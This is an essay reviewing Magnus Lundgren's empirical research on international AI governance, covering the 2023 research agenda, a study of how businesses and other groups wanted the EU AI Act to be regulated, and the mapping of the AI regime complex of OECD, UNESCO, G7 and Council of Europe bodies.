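# Magnus Lundgren on the empirical study of international AI governance institutions

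## 2021–2023: A research agenda for AI governance beyond the state

Magnus Lundgren is a Swedish political scientist at the University of Gothenburg. He worked as a policy adviser for the United Nations in Dhaka, Bangladesh, from 2007 to 2010, then took a doctorate at Stockholm University with a dissertation on international organisations as peacemakers in civil wars. His curriculum vitae lists later publications on mediation in Syria, UN peacekeeping, bargaining among EU governments over eurozone reform, and the negotiation of the Paris climate agreement. In the University of Gothenburg interview *Magnus Lundgren, Senior Lecturer*, he described international organisations and negotiations as the common theme of his research, and said he wants to know whether such organisations work in ways that are "effective and legitimate". His research has included artificial intelligence since 2021,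 when the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation gave 6 million Swedish kronor to "The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a project he led with Jonas Tallberg of Stockholm University until 2024.

Stockholm University's project *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* brought political scientists together with a lawyer, Mark Klamberg. They planned to study what the emerging international rules on AI look like, why they look that way, and what they mean for justice and democracy, focusing on weapons, law enforcement and the labour market. Six members of the team, with Lundgren listed last, set out a broader programme in *International Studies Review*. In the article, also titled *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) argued that scholars had so far mostly described AI policy or given advice on it, usually within one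 country, and had seldom tried to explain the international rules. The article collects concepts and theories from the study of other international problems and proposes how to apply them to AI, but does not test any hypotheses.

The normative half of the programme concerns which standards of democracy and justice AI governance ought to meet, and how well existing arrangements meet them. The authors apply both ideals to how rules are made and to the results of those rules. They find that the fairness of the results and the democratic quality of the procedures have been studied less.

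In the empirical half of the agenda, global governance means rule-making beyond the single state, regional or worldwide, by states, international organisations and private actors. An international organisation is a standing body that states set up, such as the OECD (a club of mostly rich market economies), UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) or the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU). Companies, business associations, campaign groups and universities are non-state actors. Since regional rules count, EU laws are part of global governance under this definition, and much of the evidence in the field is European. The authors define AI only loosely, noting that critics found the definition by the EU's expert group both too broad and too narrow. Furendal and Lundgren (2026), in *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance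 of Artificial Intelligence*, later defined AI as computational systems capable of tasks that typically require human intelligence.

### Why AI became an international matter

One of the two reasons Tallberg and colleagues give is that AI produces cross-border externalities, meaning that one country's AI activity can harm or benefit people in other countries. Their main example is lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. A state that regulates these weapons lightly may gain an advantage over stricter states. Each state then has a motive to loosen its rules, and all of them may end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. Common rules would remove that motive, so Tallberg and colleagues think a level playing field could be in the interest of all parties.

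The other reason is that companies such as Google, Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese drone maker DJI operate in many jurisdictions, so a national regulator can reach only part of what they do. The EU and the Council of Europe can respond regionally, but the leading developers are in different parts of the world, so the authors expect calls for worldwide rules to persist.

Both are reasons why somebody might want international rules, but they don't show that governments will supply them. The argument about weapons is weaker here than it looks, because a government that expects to win an arms race has much less to gain from a level playing field than one that expects to lose. The authors describe military AI as an area where states seem to see one side's gain as the other's loss. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, made the same point against a related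 book, Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. He argued that showing why "we" need global governance of AI does not explain why the states and companies that hold power over the technology would create it.

Tallberg and colleagues cited a Council of Europe inventory as evidence that a shift to the international level had begun. It listed 166 initiatives by international organisations and 154 by national authorities from 2015 to 2021, and international organisations had overtaken national authorities in 2020.

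The Council of Europe's *Datavisualisation of AI initiatives* is a "non-exhaustive" collection of "documents related to artificial intelligence", so an initiative in this count need not be a rule. Meneceur collected the entries between 2016 and 2022 and labelled each by type. In a later version of the database, 19 of the 29 entries for 2021 from the Council of Europe, the European Commission and the European Parliament are reports or studies, including one that records a conference and workshop on the future of European robotics. Only one entry is a binding instrument, the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which the EU did not adopt until 2024.

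The lead of the international organisations is also narrow. Reclassifying seven of their documents as national would reverse it, and the database counts EU bodies as international organisations. That fits the article's definition of global governance, but a reader who sees the EU as closer to a federal legislature would get a different ranking, because the Commission and the Parliament supply at least 22 of the entries for 2021 alone. The article also cites an OECD count of more than 700 national AI policy initiatives from 60 countries and territories, over four times the national figure in the Council of Europe's list. Either the list missed most national policy or the two organisations counted different things. A compiler at the Council of Europe would presumably also find the Council's own papers more easily than, for example, Indonesian ones.

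The count supports only the modest claim that, within one list, the output of international bodies grew faster than that of national authorities and was at least comparable in volume by 2020. It doesn't show how strict or effective the documents were, or whom they represented. In *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022) found that voices from the Global South were largely absent from the AI policy documents they examined. They put the same inventory at 470 documents or more by May 2021. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, all members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI, while a hundred had joined none.

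### Describing the rules

Tallberg and colleagues distinguish three ways in which international rules on AI can arise. Lawyers and governments can reinterpret an existing rule so that it covers AI. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, and states could apply these principles to autonomous weapons without amending any treaty. States can also add provisions to an existing agreement. Their example is the 1968 Vienna convention on road traffic, which governments amended in 2015 to deal with automated vehicles. Finally, states can create a new framework, such as the AI Act, either by negotiating a treaty or statute or through a change in state practice that becomes customary law.

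The distinction shows another limit of the inventory. A list of documents about AI will include most new frameworks and some amendments but almost no reinterpretations, because a court or defence ministry that reads an old rule in a new way may publish nothing with "AI" in the title. This could be a large omission. Chesterman argues that AI mostly changes activities that existing law already covers, and that governments can meet many demands for fairness and safety by applying existing human-rights and product-liability law. The gaps he does see often call for an amendment. For example, maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and many countries make it an offence to leave a car unattended.

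For the rules that researchers do find, the article offers five dimensions.

Horizontal regulation covers many uses of AI, while vertical regulation covers one use or sector, as a treaty on autonomous weapons would. Governance is centralised if it has one authoritative institution at its core, as trade does with the World Trade Organization, and decentralised if several institutions work side by side, as in environmental policy. Hard law consists of binding treaties and statutes, while soft law includes recommendations, principles, codes and declarations. Soft law can still have considerable force in practice, and the authors cite the lawyer Thomas Burri's expectation that "supersoft" standards, written outside the usual treaty forums, will dominate in AI. Regulation is public if a government makes it and private if it comes from a body such as the engineers' association IEEE, which writes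 technical standards. The last dimension separates military from non-military rules, because rivalry over security may block agreements that would be possible in commerce.

Tallberg and colleagues, for example, class both the OECD's 2019 AI Principles and the EU's AI Act as horizontal, and the Act as hard law. Their definitions determine the two instruments' other placements in the scheme.

| Dimension | OECD AI Principles | EU AI Act |
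|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical | Horizontal | Horizontal |
| Centralised or decentralised | One text among several, with no authority over other bodies | One law for the whole EU, but one text among several in the world |
| Hard or soft law | Soft: a recommendation to governments | Hard: a binding regulation |
| Public or private | Public | Public, though private standards bodies work out technical detail |
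| Military or non-military | Non-military | Non-military; military and defence uses fall outside it |

The exercise shows that centralisation is difficult to apply here, because it describes a whole field better than any one text. It also makes the two instruments look rather alike, apart from their legal force. Other researchers have since added categories. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) coded fifteen AI instruments and institutions by who may join and how much organisation supports them, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They classed entry to the OECD Principles as capability-based and entry to the AI Act as regional, and gave them organisational scores of four and five out of five respectively. An instrument can evidently be soft law and still have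 a well-equipped organisation behind it, which a single scale from hard to soft would not show.

In 2023, Tallberg and colleagues judged that AI governance as a whole mixed horizontal and vertical rules, and military and non-military ones, and that it was mostly soft, mostly public and heavily decentralised. They called the evidence preliminary, but used it to describe AI governance as a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping international arrangements on one subject with no central institution or clear hierarchy. The related term "fragmentation" means the spread of authority over one subject across several bodies whose members, rules or aims differ. Their judgement about soft law has held up fairly well. Chesterman still found international responses "overwhelmingly non-binding" in 2026, although by then the Council of Europe had produced a convention that the OECD (2026) lists as the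 first legally binding international instrument on AI.

The term "regime complex" also brings expectations from research in other fields. Scholars of regime complexes for subjects such as plant genetic resources have found that early rules constrain later ones, that governments choose whichever forum suits them, and that texts negotiated in parallel contradict each other. Because the AI complex was so young, the authors saw an unusual chance to watch these things happen from the start instead of reconstructing them afterwards.

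### Four families of explanation

Describing the rules does not explain why they take the form they do. For explanations, the article draws on three broad traditions in international relations, which focus on power, interests and ideas, and adds work on non-state actors. It does not specify what evidence would refute any of these approaches, but each relies on a mechanism specific enough to suggest some of that evidence.

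Power-based accounts start from the fact that states worry about their relative position. Strong states therefore design institutions that favour the outcomes they prefer, steer existing ones informally, or keep rules out of the areas that matter most to them. For AI, the main powers are the United States, China and the EU. These accounts would predict few binding limits on military systems and, elsewhere, rules that reflect what these three want. The article interprets the AI Act partly in this way, since the EU may use the size of its market to make its own standard global, as it did with its data protection law. Power-based accounts can also explain new organisations that compete with older ones. Guey and colleagues interpret China's 2025 proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build their own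 bodies to contest the rules of the incumbents.

A power-based account would lose support if Washington and Beijing both accepted a binding limit that weakened them militarily and gave neither an advantage, or if smaller states pushed through rules over the objections of all three powers and the three then obeyed them. Scholars have drawn different lessons from the history of nuclear weapons, which the article recommends for comparison. Maas concluded that institutions might slow the spread of military AI. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and stressed how much mistrust and fear of exploitation governments would first have to overcome.

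If interests drive the process, governments create institutions because each of them does better with the institution than without it. An organisation can supply information, make negotiation easier, and make promises credible, for instance through verification, which lets parties check that the others are keeping to an agreement. Its design should then fit the problem. Common technical standards need little policing because a country that has adopted them gains little by abandoning them. A ban on a useful weapon needs much more because every party is tempted to cheat. If states gave both problems the same light arrangements, or built elaborate inspection systems where nobody had a motive to cheat, that would count against interest-based theories.

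Tallberg and colleagues take the rapid growth of partnerships and initiatives as a sign that the functionalist approach suits AI, which is one of the article's less convincing steps. Governments that wanted to reduce the effort of negotiating would hardly set up many forums covering the same issues, and rivalry explains the overlap at least as well. The approach also risks explaining too much, since a functionalist can attribute weak rules to uncertainty about the technology and strong ones to the gravity of the risk. The theory becomes testable only if a researcher measures the problem and the governments' interests before looking at the institution, and the authors acknowledge that nobody had yet done this systematically for AI. They also point out that a handful of rich companies make the leading systems while very many people are subject to them, which should affect how governments come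 to see their interests.

Explanations based on ideas emphasise shared beliefs about what is appropriate. Campaigners and experts promote a norm, governments adopt it, and international organisations teach it to their members. If this is how rules develop, they should resemble existing norms, and governments should sometimes follow them against their own interests. As early support, the article cites a 2019 study by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of ethical guidelines, which found national standards converging on similar principles. Guey and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same study, that agreement on a few principles concealed wide disagreement about what they meant. Roche and colleagues add that the apparent consensus rests largely on documents from the Global North. Shared vocabulary alone is therefore poor evidence for the theory. A better test is whether governments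 still follow a norm when it becomes inconvenient. Chesterman notes that many governments that feared the spread of autonomous weapons quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them, out of sympathy with its defence against Russia. This wartime exception suggests that the norm was still weak, but one case does not refute the theory.

The AI Act shows how hard it is to separate these accounts using a single case. The EU wanted to project its market power, its member states stood to gain from common rules, and civil society groups had argued for years that AI policy should protect fundamental rights. The law's existence is consistent with all three accounts. To tell them apart, a researcher needs variation, such as differences in what governments asked for and got, and in which provisions survived the negotiations.

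Unlike the other three, research on non-state actors identifies who is acting but leaves open why, so it covers both a company that lobbies for its profits and a campaign group that lobbies for human rights. In this explanation, non-state actors shape rules by influencing public rule-makers. Large technology companies have money and technical knowledge that officials need, and they can use both to influence legislatures and ministries. Campaign groups have fewer resources and rely more on argument and publicity. If the explanation is right, the final rules should favour the actors with the best resources and access. Some scholars suspect that companies also adopt voluntary ethics codes to escape regulation. The explanation would be much weaker if companies had every opportunity to take part and the rules were still consistently stricter than they wanted, or if the positions of non-state actors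 bore no relation to the outcome.

Chesterman's criticism is more fundamental. A small number of private companies decide which frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release them. These companies lobby governments, but they also hold much of the power themselves. A theory that treats firms only as lobbyists of states would miss this, even with a perfect measure of lobbying. The 2023 article recognises the companies' power but treats it mainly as a means of influencing public rules.

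For empirical work on these actors, Tallberg and colleagues propose asking what they want, whether rule-makers let them in, whether they take part, and whether they change the result. This order makes practical sense because access is easy to document but is weak evidence of influence. According to the Council of Europe's *artificial intelligence* page, 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry were involved in negotiating its AI convention, but that figure does not show whose wording made it into the text. To detect influence, a researcher must first know each actor's preferences, including how strict it wants the rules to be (regulatory stringency), and then compare them with what the negotiators adopted.

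## 2023–2024: What companies and other groups wanted from the EU's AI Act

In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) took the first step that the 2023 agenda proposed for research on non-state actors. They measured how worried companies, campaign groups, universities and other organisations were about AI, and how strict these groups wanted the EU's forthcoming AI Act to be.

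The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk systems, for example in medical diagnosis or the courts. Chatbots and other limited-risk systems have only transparency requirements, and most remaining systems have none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and sets extra requirements for the most powerful ones.

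According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*, the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. Their negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after more than 37 hours of talks, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. The Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

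### Why business should want something different

Tallberg and colleagues assume that disputes over AI rules are mainly about how to balance promoting innovation against protecting people's safety, rights and values. They accept that regulation can also help innovation by giving companies a predictable market, but their argument depends only on the actors seeing a trade-off.

They then predict each group's preferences from its motives. Companies want profit, and business associations serve companies, so both should favour innovation and fewer obligations. Campaign groups act on principle, research institutes seek knowledge, and trade unions defend jobs and working conditions, so all three should put more weight on protection. Business should therefore express less concern about AI than other non-state actors and prefer laxer rules.

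The authors also expect both gaps to be wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Companies there have had more investment and tougher competition, so they are better placed to profit from a single European market for AI. Campaigners and unions there are more likely to have come across the technology's harms.

The reasoning about companies is incomplete. A firm that expects to do well across Europe has good reason to want common rules, but those rules could be strict. Strict rules might even help a market leader, which can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more sales than a smaller rival can. The prediction holds only if leading firms see obligations mainly as a constraint on their own products.

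### The 2020 consultation

The data come from a public consultation that the Commission ran from 20 February to 14 June 2020 on a White Paper setting out options for regulating AI. The online questionnaire drew 1,216 responses. The authors removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. About 40% of these came from business.

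The index of concern is the simple average of six answers, each on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Respondents rated the importance of danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination, actions that nobody can explain, difficulty in obtaining compensation, and inaccuracy. The index of regulatory stringency is the average of six more answers on the same scale, about the importance of mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and clear liability and safety rules.

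This second index measures strictness only indirectly, because a respondent can consider a rule important and still want it to be light. For example, the Computer & Communication Industry Association Europe wrote in its submission that strict liability "would have a chilling effect on innovation". Yet *AI-reglering i Europeiska unionen*, Lundgren and Tallberg's (2024) shorter analysis for the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), reported that business as a whole rated clear liability and safety rules among the most important requirements. Companies that fear lawsuits have good reason to want clear rules, even if they oppose strict ones.

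Some of the sample also falls outside Tallberg and colleagues' own definition of non-state actors, which excludes those with government funding, direction or affiliation. The "other" category, 22% of the sample, includes public authorities as well as trade unions, and many European universities would fail the definition too. This doesn't affect the business averages, but the group they are compared with includes public bodies.

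### Broad support, with business less keen

The authors compared the groups using linear regressions, with academic institutions as the baseline and standard errors that allow for similarity among respondents from the same country. The models give these average scores:

| Respondents | Share of sample | Concern about AI | Regulatory stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 40% | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 16% | 4.39 | 4.54 |
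| NGOs | 22% | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 22% | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Every group scored near the top of both scales. Even businesses, on average, rated the proposed requirements "important", so the consultation does not support the idea that European companies opposed regulation as such. How much regulation they would have accepted is less clear, because they were rating general headings before the Commission had drafted any binding text and before anyone could estimate the cost of complying.

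Business respondents scored 0.47 points below academic institutions on concern (411 responses) and 0.36 points below them on stringency (427 responses). Both estimates have a standard error of 0.09, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. They are moderate on a five-point scale, and the type of actor accounts for just under a fifth of the variation in each index. The true gap in stringency could be larger, because many respondents outside business already scored close to the maximum of 5, which left little room to record stronger demands.

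Business also differed from the other groups on each of the twelve questions separately. On the requirements, the gap between business and academic institutions was widest for human oversight (0.55 points) and training data (0.46), and narrowest for information about a system's purpose (0.23). The difference persisted when the authors controlled for country features such as population and economic development, added respondents from outside the EU, or left out those based in Belgium, where many lobbying organisations have offices.

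The written comments show the same pattern. The French aerospace company Thales complained that the consultation emphasized concerns more than opportunities. PICUM, a Brussels NGO that works for undocumented migrants, worried about AI in policing and immigration control and wanted "a trusted external actor" to check compliance.

Technology companies and their associations, about a quarter of the business respondents, averaged 3.62 on concern, against 4.02 for other businesses, a difference significant only at the 10% level. (The article's appendix reverses the two groups' labels, but only the main text's version fits the overall business average of 3.92.) On stringency, the technology group averaged 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could easily be chance. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology companies want rules as strict as those other businesses want, possibly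 because they value predictability. But the sample of about 50 technology respondents is too small to show that the two groups agree, since the data are also compatible with a true difference of half a point.

Writing for Swedish readers, Lundgren and Tallberg stressed where business and other respondents might work together. Both groups ranked breaches of fundamental rights and discrimination among their greatest concerns. Their views were closest on discrimination, where Lundgren and Tallberg expected non-state actors to find a common position most easily. Respondents who worried more about AI usually wanted stricter rules (the correlation between the two indices was 0.70). Swedish respondents were in the middle on concern and favoured fairly innovation-friendly regulation, although most differences between countries were not statistically significant.

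The two authors ended the analysis with an open question to policymakers about how to give businesses the room to innovate that they wanted while still meeting other groups' demands for protection. They had also written an op-ed on how the EU could shape global AI rules, published in the business daily *Dagens Industri* on 1 November 2023.

### Does a stronger AI industry widen the gap?

Tallberg and colleagues tested the expectation about countries using the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which combines 17 indicators such as AI companies per head and funding for start-ups. In the study, its scores run from 0 for the least developed commercial sector to 10 for the most developed. They then estimated how the difference between business and all other respondents varied with the score of the respondent's country.

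Their estimates imply that business prefers less stringent rules than the other groups do, by about 0.21 + 0.06 × the country's score. The gap is therefore 0.21 at a score of 0, 0.51 at a score of 5, and 0.81 at a score of 10. About half of the increase arises because business prefers laxer rules in countries with stronger sectors, and the other half because everyone else prefers stricter rules there.

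The calculation is imprecise because the estimate of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.03, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.12. The data are therefore compatible with a gap that hardly changes from country to country and with one that widens twice as fast as the estimate implies. The result for concern has the same rounded estimate and standard error, but it passes the usual 5% threshold, while the result for stringency does not. Tallberg and colleagues call their evidence "supportive" of both hypotheses, which slightly overstates the result for stringency.

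Both results need some caution. Only 13 countries had five or more respondents, and standard errors of this kind tend to be too small when there are few countries. The authors also assigned each organisation to the country where it reported its headquarters or office, so the Japanese company Fujitsu, for example, counts as Belgian. For such a company, the strength of the local AI sector is a poor indicator of its competitive position. The authors say that few respondents are multinationals of this sort.

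A further model in the appendix, covering only businesses, suggests that technology companies drive the pattern. With the same reversed labels corrected, concern among technology companies falls by about 0.17 points for each point on the index, while concern among other businesses hardly changes. This is what the theory should predict, since technology companies have the most to gain from a strong position in AI. It also means the business side of the result depends on roughly 50 respondents. Lundgren and Tallberg left the finding about countries out of their SIEPS analysis and presented only the other two findings.

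### From preferences to influence

Because the respondents chose to take part, the authors are cautious about generalising to organisations that did not. Some scholars of EU consultations find that the Commission has reduced the over-representation of business, while others find that business still dominates when a subject is technical and attracts little publicity. AI was technical but already widely discussed. The authors could not measure the bias in their sample because nobody has a full list of the organisations with a stake in AI. They also removed 460 responses, more than a third of the total, for lack of identification, which adds to the uncertainty.

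A bigger limitation is that the consultation closed more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of its twelve questions was about general-purpose models. Tallberg and colleagues acknowledge that the debate had since changed, but they chose this consultation because later ones were narrower and drew fewer responses.

By 2023 much of the lobbying was about these newer systems, then often called foundation models. In June about 150 executives signed an open letter against the Parliament's position, warning that Europe would "miss the chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde". In September the Swedish business confederation argued in *To regulate or not regulate generative AI* (Svenskt Näringsliv, 2023) that disproportionate rules prompted by "the ChatGPT storm" would harm every other use of the models. In late November, Meyer's *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in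 serious doubt* (2023) described the Act as "faltering in the home stretch". Days later, Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* called foundation models a "thorny issue" on which the negotiators still had to agree.

Some governments held similar views to business. After the December deal, France and Germany were among the member states that argued for looser requirements on the most powerful models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The member states' ambassadors still approved the deal on 2 February 2024, and a source told the news agency that the text had changed little at the last minute.

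The direction of this lobbying is consistent with the 2020 results, but its success is harder to judge. Business did not keep general-purpose models out of the Act, though it may have weakened the chapter on them. Finding out would require comparing successive drafts with what particular companies had asked for. The survey averages would help little, because they give a large AI developer the same weight as any other company that responded.

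The 2026 revision is a closer test because it concerned requirements that the questionnaire had covered. Apart from liability, the six headings from 2020 largely reappear in the Act as duties for high-risk systems. Koever (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that on 7 May 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed to weaken some of the rules for industry and delay others considerably. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay in reaching one to disagreement over products already subject to EU safety laws.

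The Parliament approved the revision by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The vote took place on 16 June, and the Council gave its approval on 29 June, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026). Şeker (2026) reported in *AB, yüksek riskli yapay zeka kurallarını erteledi* that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which would have applied from August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The revision also removed overlapping safety rules for machinery. It made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI tools that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse.

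Business had wanted laxer rules and got at least a postponement, but the revision also had a practical cause. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards that would help companies show compliance, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first such standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The EU might have delayed the rules for this reason even without lobbying, so the outcome doesn't show how much influence business had.

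Observers also disagree about how much business gained. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only bought time. She is right that most of the postponed requirements remain in the law, but a company that would have had to comply in August 2026 still benefits from sixteen more months, which also leave time for further lobbying.

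Lundgren and his colleagues also planned two papers that remain unfinished. The first, on member states' bargaining success in the AI Act negotiations, could show which governments got what they asked for, as his earlier work did for the eurozone. The second, on the public's preferences on AI regulation, would help show whether campaign groups or companies, both of which claimed to serve the public, were closer to its views.

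## 2024–2026: Mapping the international bodies that govern AI

The AI Act is one of many international arrangements on AI. Johannes Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg set out to describe them as a whole in "The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence", which Lundgren's curriculum vitae lists as forthcoming in *Global Studies Quarterly*. Geith, the first author, is a doctoral student whom Lundgren co-supervises. His dissertation covers regional and global attempts at cooperation on AI, according to his Stockholm University page.

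Guey and colleagues, who build on the article, call it the first systematic analysis of the AI regime complex. They report that its three authors coded more than a hundred institutions and found that the field has no hierarchy and is concentrated in Europe, and that different bodies do rather similar work. *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, a related conference paper by Geith, describes a new dataset of international AI institutions covering 2015 to 2024. Such a count was the obvious next step after the 2023 agenda, which had applied the term "regime complex" to AI on preliminary evidence.

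The concentration in Europe may partly reflect where these bodies have their headquarters. Paris hosts the OECD and UNESCO, Strasbourg the Council of Europe, and Geneva several UN agencies, so a count of headquarters would favor Europe even if every country belonged to all of them. Counting members, or the governments that proposed each body, could give a different result.

### Scale, diversity, density and hierarchy

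Geith's conference paper uses four dimensions to describe a regime complex. Tallberg and colleagues had already named the first three in 2023, drawing on work by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Oliver Westerwinter on regime complexes in general. In broad terms, they mean the following:

| Dimension | What it measures | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Number of institutions working on the subject | A handful | Dozens or hundreds |
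| Diversity | How much the institutions differ in type | All are, say, treaty organisations | Treaty organisations, informal clubs and private standard-setters work side by side |
| Density | How far members and tasks overlap | Each institution has its own members and tasks | The same states deal with the same questions in several places |
| Hierarchy | Whether some institutions have authority over others | All are formally equal | One can overrule or direct the rest |

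A regime complex by definition has no clear hierarchy, but hierarchy comes in degrees, so the fourth dimension is still useful. Governments could, for example, agree that one organisation's definitions apply everywhere and leave all other questions open.

Even the number of institutions depends on what counts as one. Fourteen states and the EU launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020 to promote responsible AI. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that it grew to 29 members but suffered from an uncertain budget, an unclear mandate and the dominance of France and Canada. In 2024 it tied itself more closely to the OECD's work on AI while keeping its own name, so a researcher could reasonably count GPAI and the OECD as either one institution or two after that date.

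Density is the hardest of the four to picture, so consider an invented example in which three AI bodies draw their members from five states, P, Q, R, S and T. The Forum consists of P, Q and R, the Council of Q, R and S, and the Network of R, S and T. A simple measure of the overlap between two bodies is the number of members they share divided by the number of states in at least one of them.

| Pair | Shared members | States in at least one | Overlap |
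|---|---|---|---|
| Forum and Council | Q and R | 4 | 0.50 |
| Council and Network | R and S | 4 | 0.50 |
| Forum and Network | R | 5 | 0.20 |

The average is 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no two bodies share a member and 1 means all three have the same members. If Q took T's place in the Network, the average would rise to 0.67. R belongs to all three bodies, so it can take a proposal to whichever is most likely to accept it, while P can take one only to the Forum.

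The choice of formula can greatly change the result. All seven G7 states belong to the UN, which has 193 members, so this measure puts their overlap at 7/193, or about 0.04. Dividing the seven shared members by the size of the smaller body instead gives 1. Shared members also matter less if the bodies have different tasks, such as writing ethical principles and setting technical standards. A full measure of density would have to include tasks as well.

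Many middle powers belong to more than one international AI governance group. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers jurisdictions including Brazil, Kenya, Japan and the EU. Fourteen of the twenty belong to GPAI and sixteen to the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima process, so at least ten must belong to both. The sample is not random, and many poorer countries belong to neither group.

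### Why there are so many

In his conference paper *The AI governance regime complex*, Geith (2026) attributes the rapid growth in institutions to cross-border externalities, which led governments and non-state actors to seek global solutions. One organisation could in principle have met this demand for international rules, but he adds that AI was a new issue in a "densely institutionalized space". Existing organisations had staff, members and regular meetings, so they could put AI on the agenda much faster than governments could negotiate a new treaty body.

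Natorski's classification fits this account. Of the 17 frameworks he lists, 11 grew out of existing organisations or forums and six were new. The ratio is rough because he chose examples rather than counting the whole field. He also places a planned Latin American and Caribbean council on AI among the existing frameworks, although ministers decided to work towards it only in 2023. A stronger test would compare AI with issues that arose when there were fewer international organisations. Geith's chapter compares AI with other transnational issues, but mainly to draw lessons about effective governance.

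### What the main bodies do

The OECD supplies much of the shared vocabulary of AI governance. Its 2019 Recommendation on AI had 47 adherents by 2024, including nine non-members such as Argentina and Brazil. G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from it. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention use similar wording. It also tracks national policy in the inventory that the 2023 agenda cited. A government representative at the OECD told Natorski that the South Korean chairman had steered the drafting towards a text the United States could accept. That probably helped the principles spread, but may also have limited their requirements.

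UNESCO reaches far more countries. All 193 of its member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, when the United States was only an observer. An expert group wrote the first draft, which governments then negotiated. Natorski writes that Russia, Iran and others strongly opposed the multilateral approach promoted mainly by Western countries, and wanted each state to keep control over AI. These governments still joined the consensus, which suggests that they did not expect a recommendation to constrain them much.

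The G7 has concentrated on the companies that build advanced AI systems. Through the Hiroshima process, which Japan started during its 2023 presidency, it adopted guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. By July 2025 the process's Friends Group included 54 states and the EU, with India, Kenya and Vietnam among the members. A parallel group for other partners includes Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Natorski notes, however, that the G7 let each jurisdiction apply the code in its own way. A state can join the Friends Group by supporting the spirit of the process, so the group's size is weak evidence about what developers do.

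On 17 May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which non-European states may also join, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Council's 46 members negotiated the text with observers such as the United States, Canada and Japan, and with six other states, including Australia and Peru.

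The treaty's rules bind a party only after that party has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. Adoption and signature are not enough. According to the wiki article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January, for example, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

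The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts towards the five needed for the convention to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists signatures but no ratifications for Canada, Israel and Japan, which are outside Europe, or for Iceland and Georgia, which signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. Albania signed only in June 2026.

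The EU can directly bind only companies that do business in its market. Its rules could spread further if companies apply them everywhere because separate versions of a product are expensive, or if foreign governments copy them. *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, an article on the AI Act and global standard-setting, attributes the EU's influence to its market size, regulatory capacity and preference for high standards. It adds that this influence depends on the product and on how many international institutions already deal with the subject.

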